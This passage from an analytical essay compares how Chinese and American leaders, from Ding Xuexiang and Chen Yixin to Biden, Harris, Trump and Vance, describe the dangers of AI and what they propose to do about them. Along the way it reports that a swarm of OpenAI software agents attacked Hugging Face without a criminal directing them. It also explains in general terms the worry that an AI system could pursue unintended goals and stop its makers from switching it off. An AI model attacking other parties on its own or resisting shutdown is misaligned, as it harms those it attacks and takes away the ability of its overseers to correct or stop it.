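Analysts disagree about how much of this was new. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025) treats the remarks as a restatement of positions China had gradually staked out, with the unspoken message that "China is not the US". Concordia AI considers them a sign of heightened concern, finding that nobody had previously applied "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to international rivalry in AI. It adds that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they did so in finance, the government tended to act as well. Both can be right, since the line about brakes repeats the old pairing of development and security, while the line about competition goes further. Concordia's comparison with finance is less persuasive, because Chinese officials can order Chinese banks to lend less but cannot order American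 companies to slow down.

Ding's remark carries weight partly because he heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which makes him China's top official for science. Tse, who founded Concordia AI, relied on that rank in his *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, where he argued against Americans who say that China does not care about AI safety. He quotes the brake sentence and draws the lesson that "true speed requires control". That is a fair reading, but the American enthusiasts he addresses could agree with it and still want to develop AI faster.

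MIRI's memo, which collects evidence that China is willing to coordinate on AI, makes the reverse selection. It quotes Ding on the gray rhino, the UN and Ali Baba's cave but omits the brakes and any mention of accelerating. Bela and colleagues put Ali Baba and Pandora in their headline. Concordia's summary is the most complete of these, covering the brakes, the competition, the UN and the poorer countries. But like MIRI's memo, it omits Ding's assurance that China's regulation was already robust, the part that least suits an argument that Chinese leaders are worried.

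### The ambassador and the premier

Other officials have been more direct about loss of control. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He wanted to ensure that autonomous machines do not kill and that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments", according to the text MIRI quotes. This was three years before Xi's call in Shanghai to forestall loss of control. The Security Council deals with war, so killing machines were a natural subject there. A diplomat's speech also commits the party to less than Xi's own words do.

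Li Qiang, the premier, ranks second in the party, above Ding. According to Concordia AI, he stressed AI safety at Davos in 2024, a year before Ding's visit. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that the following month's World AI Conference in Shanghai would be an early test of how seriously China's top leaders took the safety of the most advanced systems. Li spoke there and asked governments to form "a global AI governance framework that has broad consensus as soon as possible". MIRI lists this among its promising signals. The sentence conveys urgency, but it mentions no danger and could apply equally to technical standards for self-driving cars. The phrase about broad consensus closely matches one Xi used to the Politburo in April. Li was probably repeating the agreed line, so the sentence is little evidence of his own views.

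Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, who represented Xi at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, stayed just as close to the standard wording. Concordia AI reports that he promised cooperation that would promote development while safeguarding AI security. He was more senior than the vice-minister China had sent to the first such summit, in Britain in 2023.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, whose ministry catches foreign spies and does much of China's own spying, gave the most detailed list of dangers. The magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China published his article on AI on 13 September 2026. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet.

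Chen put the threat to political security first. He wrote that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this directly threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". His second risk was hacking. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* notes that he named two American models as examples, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In his view, both showed that AI was making it much easier to find and exploit software weaknesses, which endangered the networks that run essential services.

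His third risk was the loss of secrets. He wrote that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to sift data about China, and that careless Chinese users hand sensitive material to foreign chatbots. Chen's article also criticises "lobster", the nickname of an open-source software agent that became a craze in China early in 2026. His concern was that outsiders could use it to take remote control of a user's device, not that the agent itself might disobey.

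Chen's fourth risk was countries using their lead in AI to restrict others. He did not name the United States, but Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao interpreted the passage as criticism of it in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, and his complaints about export blacklists and technology controls make that reading very likely. The fifth was the strain on government at home from biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The last was war, in which Chen wrote that AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one, citing the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

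Only the fifth risk lacks an obvious adversary, and none of the six is loss of control. World Journal also contrasts the list with American warnings that AI might escape control or threaten humanity. The day before the article appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace because AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. Bloomberg found no sign that the timing was coordinated, and Chen did not mention the American appeals, though others in China did. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a Cold War manual. The newspaper had a specific grievance, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China.

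Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whose comments World Journal relays from *The New York Times*, thinks Chen was drawing a red line before the September summit between Trump and Xi. In his view, Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries and will not trade political security for an international agreement. Chen's list supports the point about adversaries, but the point about an agreement goes further than his article, which also called for fair and open international rules while opposing "hegemonism and technological barriers". Chen was also writing in Chinese for a regulator's magazine, whose most immediate readers were officials and companies in China.

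Even Chen did not ask China to slow down. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls for "high-level security and efficient governance" to promote AI's development, the same argument Ding made with his remark about brakes. He wants more research on chips and software, along with stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and faster work on AI laws.

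### The danger and the job

| Speaker | Office | Danger he stressed | Remedy he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Ambassador to the UN | Runaway AI, machines that kill on their own | Risk warnings, testing, a stop button |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Vice-premier in charge of science | Disorderly competition between countries | Strong rules under the UN |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Premier | None in the sentence quoted above | A global framework, soon |
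| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Minister of state security | Subversion, hacking, spying, foreign controls | Security reviews, monitoring, laws |

The officials' concerns roughly matched their jobs. The ambassador to a body that deals with war spoke of weapons, and the minister responsible for catching spies spoke of espionage. Chen's remedies would also give security officials more to do, so his list is partly an argument for his own ministry. That is a reason not to assume the leadership ranks the threats as he does, though the threats may still be real.

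Four statements are too few to show whether a speaker's job, his audience or the date shaped what he said. Chen was writing after American companies had built models that could find software flaws at scale, and Ding could not have cited those models in January 2025. The diplomatic occasion, the day after Trump's inauguration, also explains Ding's warning about competition better than his science portfolio does.

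Ding's remark about brakes is somewhat better evidence of real concern than Chen's much longer list, even though Ding was speaking to a foreign audience that he wanted to reassure. Chen, as security minister, would be expected to warn of threats whatever he thought of AI, whereas Ding, as the official in charge of science, has good reason to want Chinese laboratories to move quickly.

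## Joe Biden and Kamala Harris: promise and peril

Joe Biden and Kamala Harris described particular harms from AI, such as forged phone calls, wrongful arrests and cancelled health plans, whereas Xi has listed remedies for dangers that he seldom names. Almost all of the harms Biden and Harris described came from people misusing AI or from software making mistakes about people. In their main speeches from June 2023 to January 2025, only one passage plainly describes AI surpassing the humans who built it, and in it Biden was repeating what some scientists had told him.

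### "Some are very worried"

In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023), delivered on 1 June, Biden told the new officers that technologies from AI to 3D printing could change the character of war. He recalled meeting eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and said, "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning." He called AI an incredible opportunity that left "a lot to deal with".

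Biden attributed the worry to some scientists and gave only part of their argument. The danger comes when a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and plans well enough to stop them from switching it off. Biden mentioned only the planning, which is not dangerous by itself. A chess program plans better than its owner but harms nobody, because the owner can switch it off.

News outlets reported the remark differently. The Washington Examiner (2023) opened its story by saying Biden had warned that AI could overtake human thinking, and mentioned the scientists in the next paragraph. Fox News (2023) wrote that scientists were warning about AI, which is closer to what he said. Still, Biden probably took the worry seriously, since he chose to raise it at a military graduation and did not dismiss it.

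Biden called climate change "existential" that day in Colorado, at the United Nations that September and in his farewell address. He also discussed AI in all three speeches but never applied the word to it.

### Who governs whom

Biden came closest to describing loss of control in his own words on 19 September 2023, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023). He said AI held "enormous potential and enormous peril", and that governments had to make sure "we govern this technology, not the other way around". The last phrase could refer to machines ruling people, but it is at least as likely to refer to governments using cameras and software to track their critics, since Biden had just asked that new technologies serve as "tools of opportunity, not as weapons of oppression". He also promised to work on the risks with other leaders, "including our competitors".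 Two months later he discussed AI with Xi at Woodside, California.

He used the line again on 30 October, when he signed an executive order on AI that Trump would revoke on returning to office, but this time he broke off partway through. The transcript of Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) reads "we need to govern this technology, not—and there's no other way around it". The sentence now meant that regulation was unavoidable and no longer mentioned the possibility that technology might govern people.

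The rest of the speech was about more familiar dangers. Biden said he was invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents use in wars and pandemics, to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before release. But he then described a weaker duty, to tell the government about these systems and share their test results. He asked the Department of Energy to guard against chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and warned that "in the wrong hands" AI would help hackers attack the software that society depends on.

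Biden was liveliest when he spoke about fraud. He said swindlers can imitate a voice from a three-second recording, and that he had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" The audience laughed. He told them such a fake could fool them as well as their families, and that criminals use fakes to get money from people who think a relative is in trouble. The order directed the Department of Commerce to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content. A label helps when the maker of a recording is honest enough to attach it, so it would do less against the swindlers Biden described than against confusion in general.

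He also spoke about teenagers hooked on social media, software that landlords use to choose tenants, and workers whose jobs AI might disrupt. He closed by saying that Americans could meet the moment "with hope and not fear".

### Harris widens "existential"

Harris gave the administration's most disputed speech on AI on 1 November 2023 at the American embassy in London, shortly before joining the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) began with the threat of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons. She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity".

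Harris also said that other threats were already causing harm. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy overwhelmed by disinformation. She said the definition of "AI safety" had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". The next day, in her *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), she said people should define existential threats "not only by what they may be but who they may harm".

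In debates about AI, "existential" usually refers to the survival of humanity or the permanent loss of its future. Harris applied it to harms that can wreck one person's life. Whether that was realistic or evasive depends partly on how one thinks the word should be used.

There is a good case that Harris was being realistic. Her examples were harms that courts, regulators and voters could recognise in 2023, and governments know roughly what to do about them. They can give the patient a right of appeal and forbid police to arrest anyone on a computer's match alone. They know far less about how to regulate a machine that does not exist yet. Harris also called the larger threats profound and said they needed global action. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* (2023) similarly described her plans as measures against both everyday threats and threats to the human race.

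The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) took the opposite view and dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle" on what it considered the most important issue facing humanity. It overstated how widely people agree on AI's importance, but there is a better argument for its view. An insurer can restore a cancelled plan and pay compensation, but nobody can undo an extinction, so the world has to prevent it the first time, which calls for different work by different people. If "existential" covers both, an official can claim to be tackling existential risk while only auditing insurance software.

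The transcript suggests that this criticism is partly aimed at the wrong passage. Harris added dangers to the list and removed none. But the threats to humanity she began with, cyberattacks and bioweapons, both need a human attacker. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) quotes the same two examples. Five months earlier, Biden had told the cadets that some scientists feared the systems themselves. Harris did not mention this in London. That omission came before she broadened the word "existential" with the health plan example, and did not depend on it.

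Harris's career helps explain this emphasis. When a reporter at Bletchley asked about the coming elections in Britain and America, she recalled that as a senator she had helped investigate Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and she called disinformation "one of the greatest threats to democracy". She had also been a prosecutor for many years. Both jobs had taught her to look for a culprit and a victim, but there may be no culprit if people lose control of AI.

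### Two sentences to Congress

In January 2024 somebody used an AI imitation of Biden's voice in deceptive automated phone calls, according to Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024). His State of the Union address on 7 March included two short sentences on AI, in a list of bills that he hoped both parties would pass.

Transcripts of Biden's 2024 State of the Union address differ on one line about AI. In the American Presidency Project's version, he asks Congress to "harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril", which makes AI the protection rather than the danger. The CBS News transcript, quoted in VentureBeat's *Pres Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024), reads "and protect us from its peril". The CBS wording must be what the speechwriters intended, since Biden asks Congress in the next sentence to ban AI voice impersonations. But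 the White House corrected several other slips in the American Presidency Project's text and left this one, so he may well have said it that way. Either way, the line is not evidence that his view had changed.

### Humility abroad, rivalry at home

Biden spoke more seriously about AI in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* on 24 September 2024 than in his first remarks there on the subject. He said the risks ran "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons". He admitted that no one knew how AI would evolve, and asked the other leaders how the world should govern it and whether it would support human dignity or give dictators "more powerful shackles". He said there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than AI.

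Biden said that as AI grows more powerful, it must become more responsive to "our collective needs and values". His next sentence was about sharing AI's benefits fairly, so he was more likely thinking about who gains from the technology, though an engineer could read the words as a technical requirement for alignment.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, Biden reviewed his foreign policy at the State Department and asked his successor to carry on his work on AI and climate change. Michigan Public's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) found the choice of subjects somewhat surprising. In his farewell address two days later (*‘I Want to Warn the Country’*, 2025), Biden told Americans that nothing offered "more profound possibilities and risks" than AI, including for humanity. Without safeguards, he said, it could threaten people's rights, privacy, work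 and way of life, and the country's defence. He wanted AI to be "good for all humankind", and said that "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of A.I."

At home, Biden asked for both American leadership in AI and safeguards, without saying which should take priority. The two aims are compatible if the country that builds the strongest systems also sets the safety rules, but they conflict if the race leaves less time for testing. Biden had recognised this difficulty at the UN, where he said that countries and companies were racing towards "uncertain frontiers" and asked for an equally urgent effort on safety.

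He also said that in the age of AI "the people must govern". Most of the address was about oligarchy, and shortly before this passage he had warned of a "tech-industrial complex", echoing President Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry. By "the people" he therefore meant voters, and he feared rule by billionaires more than rule by machines. Biden's phrase would put elected governments, not party officials, in charge of AI, but like Xi's "human control", it leaves open whether anyone could control the systems themselves.

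### How often they named each danger

| Occasion | Loss of control | Fraud | Other misuse | Discrimination | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, Air Force Academy, June 2023 | Some scientists' worry | No | Only in general terms | No | No |
| Biden, UN, September 2023 | Possibly ("govern") | No | Oppression | No | No |
| Biden, executive order, October 2023 | No | Voice scams | Hacking, weapons, fake news | Housing, benefits, hiring | Disrupted jobs |
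| Harris, London, November 2023 | No | No | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, deepfakes | Facial recognition | Workers' rights, in passing |
| Harris, Bletchley, November 2023 | No | No | Disinformation | No | No |
| Biden, State of the Union, March 2024 | No | Voice impersonation | No | No | No |
| Biden, UN, September 2024 | No | No | Bioweapons, disinformation, dictators | No | Work will change |
| Biden, farewell, January 2025 | No | No | No specific case | "Our rights" | "How we work" |

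Biden or Harris named a specific misuse of AI, such as fraud, on six of the eight occasions, and discrimination by software on two. They discussed the danger to jobs in any detail only once, when Biden signed the order. Biden never asserted in these speeches that AI might escape human control.

Biden may still have thought it possible. The executive order listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers that would bring a model under the new rules, so officials around him knew of the problem and took it seriously enough to include it. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement was about military command and would make sense even if AI never disobeyed anyone.

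### Their answers to the four questions

Biden and Harris warned most often about misuse, especially deception by scammers, abusive partners or foreign governments. Biden did not bluntly state the fear of falling behind, Xi's main theme, until his farewell address.

Biden and Harris usually described AI as a threat to individuals with rights, such as patients, tenants and workers, or to democracy as a whole. Harris spoke in London of danger to humanity, and Biden mentioned risks for humanity in his last address without saying what they were.

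Biden and Harris looked mainly to law for remedies, and both asked Congress to legislate. Harris called the companies' voluntary promises "an initial step" and warned that without strong oversight some firms would put profit before public safety. They also sought shared norms abroad, including an American declaration on the military use of AI, which had 30 supporters when Harris spoke in London and 60 by Biden's count the following year. Neither proposed to pause development. Harris rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and innovating, a point similar to Ding's about brakes.

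These positions also served their interests. American companies led in AI, so Washington stood to benefit if other countries copied its rules, and Harris said that domestic policy should be a model for others. At the signing, Biden listed his limits on advanced chip exports among his safety measures, although they also protected the American lead. At home, harms to civil rights and wages mattered to groups that Democrats relied on. Before he turned to AI that day, Biden spent several minutes praising the car workers' union for its new contract, and he credited civil rights leaders with helping to shape the order. Voters in 2023 were also more likely to have received a scam call than to have encountered software that resisted its operators.

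## Donald Trump: "dangerous", "hoax", and "we have to be careful"

In February 2024 Donald Trump, who was running against Biden, called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", which was stronger language than Biden used about it in any of his main speeches. In September 2026, as president, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and two months later he told foreign leaders that "we have to be careful" with the technology. These remarks are more consistent than they seem, because the harms Trump admits are mostly ones that people cause with AI, while the danger he mocks is a takeover by machines. His view of what governments should do has changed more. As a candidate he wanted action "fast", and as president he opposes anything that might "control or stifle" AI.

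### The fake endorsement

Trump made the first remark to Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business. According to The Hill's *Trump*, she asked about a central bank digital currency, and he called it dangerous because people could wake up to empty accounts. He then brought up AI himself and said there was "no real solution" to it. The Washington Times (2024) left out his "maybe" in its opening sentence, which made him sound surer than he was.

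Trump complained that somebody had made a fake video in which he gave a speech about a product he had never endorsed, and he said that even experts could not tell the difference. He called this "so scary" and a tremendous security problem that "they better get working on right now", but did not say who should do what. Three months earlier, Biden had gotten a laugh with a similar story about a fake of himself.

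Trump told the story again on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of the YouTuber Logan Paul, in an episode released on 13 June 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump*, he said the voice and lips were perfect, which he found "very disconcerting". This time, TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024) reports, he also imagined a worse fake, a video in which an American president announces that 13 nuclear missiles will land within 13 minutes. A rival leader who believed it might fire back. Trump said he had asked Elon Musk whether that leader could check the video, and Musk had told him there was no way. A nuclear power would also consult its radar and satellites, but those can fail too. In 1983, according to TIME, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles that did not exist, and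 an officer chose to ignore the warning.

In the same conversation, seven months before he took office, Trump called AI a "superpower". He said America had "to take the lead over China" and complained that environmentalists' worries about energy could hold the country back. He said "super geniuses" in San Francisco had explained AI to him and given his campaign $12 million. He also mentioned that some people say AI will take over the human race, but neither agreed nor disagreed with them.

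### Electricity, and a warning at the United Nations

Trump gave a 54-minute speech on AI policy in Washington on 23 July 2025 and signed executive orders. David Sacks, his AI adviser, organised the event with his colleagues from the *All-In* podcast, and many technology company leaders attended. Trump spent nearly five of the first six minutes on trade deals, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Speech* (2025). The first problem with AI he raised was a shortage of electricity. He told the guests they needed twice as much as the country then produced for all purposes.

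He was more cautious at the UN General Assembly that September, where he asked governments to stop developing biological and nuclear weapons. He said an AI system, still in development, could help verify that they had stopped. The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025) reports that he said AI could be "one of the great things ever" but also dangerous. He did not explain the danger. He reserved his strongest language for nuclear weapons, which he said might literally end the world, much as Biden had reserved "existential" for climate change.

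### Anthropic, "a week ago, maybe"

Trump said more about AI's dangers on 18 June 2026, at the end of a long interview with Marc Caputo of Axios, mostly about the war with Iran. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) gives the full exchange. Caputo asked whether he saw AI as a weapon. "Improperly used, it could be," Trump said, and predicted that AI would bring medical cures 25 years early.

He then brought up a "situation" with Anthropic and said the government had not liked what the company was doing. Caputo asked whether Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei, threatened national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," Trump said. He had met Amodei the day before at the G7 summit in France and found him nice, smart and responsible. Trump said people can go to prison "immediately for that", without saying what "that" was, and that a competitor that owned part of Anthropic had reported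 it.

Neither man named a model, so it is unclear whether the dispute concerned Claude Mythos, the Anthropic system whose hacking ability Chen Yixin later cited as a danger to China. Trump said he would consider using the Defense Production Act to control AI, as Biden had, though he doubted he would need to. "We are going to find the bad and we're going to stop it," he said, but he thought the good far outweighed the bad.

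In August, Trump called opponents of AI data centres "backwards and poor", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

### The posts of 14 September 2026

Trump's most famous remarks on AI came in reply to people who build it. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Early in September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as The Journal reports. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay urging a slower pace, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) counted nine posts by Trump the following Monday, on subjects from AI to oil prices.

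In the longest of these, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet. He also claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier.

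Trump meant his question about the executives to raise suspicion, but people who ask for rules that would cost them money may well believe in the danger. Suspicion makes more sense if the rules would hurt smaller rivals more than the companies asking for them, but Trump claimed that the rules would ruin those companies.

Trump attacked the critics' motives in other posts that day, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) prints. He wrote that the people who fear AI and dislike data centres are the same ones who warned that climate change would end the world, and that they would turn out to be working against American interests. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and ridiculed the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". RedState agrees with him, arguing that predictions of disaster usually fail. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but the Hugging Face attack had already happened, though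 it was far from a takeover. Amodei, Altman and Musk also run companies that depend on data centres, so they can hardly oppose them.

In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His example was "Dario", whom he had praised in June but now thought was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

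Trump's claim about Anthropic is hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger is a hoax. If "all other things bad" is a hoax, his government had nothing to stop. The most sensible way to reconcile the two posts is to read "all other things bad" as an exaggeration. Trump would then be saying that the machines will not rise up, but that companies may still do harm and he will prevent it.

Even on that reading, Trump concedes a good deal to Amodei. To stop something "potentially bad", officials must judge in advance what a system or a company might do, and they need rules or evidence to judge by. The Associated Press reports in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Officials who ban a model, rather than only prosecuting people who misuse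 it, presumably think it could do serious harm, at least in the wrong hands. Trump and Amodei therefore disagree partly about whether a president should decide case by case or follow rules that outlast him. A strong president is also a temporary guardrail, since Trump's term ends in January 2029, and he can act only on what he knows.

Trump repeated the message by telephone that day. He called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told thousands of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

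A week later, on 21 September, he posted that the fear that AI would kill everyone was even more of a hoax than climate change, but added, "We will be careful". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) quotes his explanation that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". But he promised to "only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)".

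### A new name for AI

Trump announced the new name the next day at the UN General Assembly. He said that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake, and that "it's actually amazing", as Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. The same day, he said that official documents would use the new term (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He had first asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people answered and 65% preferred "super", according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

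He made the change official on 29 September by signing an executive order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence". Under the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports and must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old term, though they need not rewrite older documents. In the order's statement of purpose, Trump praises the technology's promise and limitless opportunities and mentions no danger.

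Under the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it covers a program that picks out tax returns for audit. Trump has also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition, which may be broader or narrower.

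Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's reputation. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a data centre in their community. But researchers already use the word Trump chose for the kind of AI that Coxon and others fear, while the administration also applies it to the tax program. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicts confusion, and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence.

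### "Almost completely good"

On 19 November 2026 Trump told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which they had to manage very carefully, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He did not say what the bad elements were. Xi, the host, had not mentioned AI's risks in his own speech to the same leaders.

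Accounts of the speech differ on one word. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, Anews and VOA report that Trump opposes any form of "globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times has "robust regulation". "Globalist" is probably right, since three of the four outlets have it and it suits a speech to foreign governments. It would limit his objection to international rules, whereas "robust" would extend it to strong American ones. But he went on to reject "anything to control or stifle SI", which covers both kinds of rules.

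### Why the remarks vary

There are three plausible explanations for why Trump's statements about AI vary. He may say what suits his audience. He may accept that people can misuse AI but deny that machines could take over. Or his view may have changed after AI became central to his economic programme.

| Remark | He speaks to his audience | He grants misuse, denies takeover | The economy changed his view |
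|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business, February 2024 | Weak fit: he raised AI unasked | Fits: deepfakes | Fits: he wanted action |
| Logan Paul, June 2024 | Fits: Paul was also alarmed | Mostly: he did not deny takeover | Partly: he already wanted to beat China |
| UN, September 2025 | Possible | Unclear: he named no danger | Does not fit |
| Axios, June 2026 | Fits: Caputo asked about weapons | Fits: "improperly used" | Partly: the good "far outweighs the bad" |
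| Posts, 14 September 2026 | Does not fit most voters | Mostly, except "all other things bad" | Fits |
| Post, 21 September 2026 | Does not fit most voters | Fits: police and prosecutors | Partly: "We will be careful" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Weak fit: his host had avoided the subject | Unclear: "bad elements" | Partly: opposes control, grants risk |

The audience explains some of his emphasis. He talked about electricity to people who needed it, and he reassured investors at the All-In Summit. But the September posts were a poor way to please the public. He published them seven weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters opposed data centres and feared for their jobs, as the Associated Press notes in Business Standard. Some of his own movement also disagreed with him. The Journal reports that Steve Bannon, his former adviser, was about to appear with Sanders at an event for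 "pro-human" AI.

The distinction between misuse and takeover best explains which dangers Trump admits. It also fits the remedy in his post of 21 September, since prosecutors can charge a person but not a machine. But he has never stated the distinction himself, and in 2024 he did not object when the idea of a takeover came up. The distinction is also not always clear, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a criminal directing them, and it would be odd to call that misuse.

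The economic account best explains what he wants done about AI. In February 2024 he demanded a quick solution to deepfakes. AI spending has produced a large share of the country's economic growth in his second term, according to the Associated Press. He now treats calls for restraint as an attack on that growth. Basu thinks Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own, and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Basu writes that Trump "has been an AI accelerationist from the start", which is true of his presidency but not of the Fox Business interview.

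The dates do not prove that the economy caused the change. Donors, advisers such as Sacks and a sincere fear of China all pushed him the same way, some of them before he took office. He also voiced caution again in Shenzhen, when AI mattered more to the economy than ever. It seems most likely that he has always thought AI powerful and open to abuse, and that he now has much more to lose from rules.

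### The danger of losing the lead

Like Xi, Trump talks more about falling behind than about anything AI itself might do. On 14 September he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In his posts that month he ridiculed robots in the streets but did not mention the job losses that worried many voters. Besides falling behind, the only danger he discusses specifically is deepfakes, and his vivid remarks about them date from 2024.

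As a candidate, Trump saw himself as a victim of AI and could imagine the whole world suffering if a fake video started a nuclear war. As president, he has mostly described a threat to America from people who would slow AI down. He told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". In those posts he mentions the danger to humanity only to ridicule it, whereas Biden and Xi have both spoken of it seriously.

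Trump would rely on the president, the police and prosecutors to deal with AI's dangers, using powers he says the government already has. He has not asked for new laws to make AI safer, and he rejects international rules. His answer to the fear of falling behind is more practical. He would let companies build their own power plants beside their data centres, an idea he claimed as his own in the June interview.

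His positions suit his political and financial interests. The stock market fell on the morning of 14 September at the prospect of slower AI building, and his party was about to face an election. The New Republic reports that his 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in purchases of shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Relying on presidential judgment instead of rules also gives him power over the companies, because their heads cannot be sure what he will forbid. His description of Amodei went from "nice guy" to "perfect little angel" in three months, during which Amodei publicly asked for a slower pace.

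## JD Vance: opportunity, then jobs, privacy and suspicion of the AI companies

Like Trump, JD Vance says machines will not take over the world, but he names more dangers than Trump does and distrusts the companies that build AI. In February 2025 he spoke of AI mainly as an opportunity that regulators might waste. By December 2026 he was warning that AI could spy on Americans, censor them and leave many of them poor, though he still resisted the safety rules that AI companies were asking for.

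### Paris, February 2025

Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Ding's answer at Davos. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of the first such summit in 2023.

Vance said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that other countries should choose the United States as their partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, that nobody should turn American systems into tools of censorship, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers. Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

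Vance dismissed the danger to jobs, saying that AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point". He also said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but did not explain which worries he meant. He did not mention loss of control or the bioweapons that had alarmed Harris in London.

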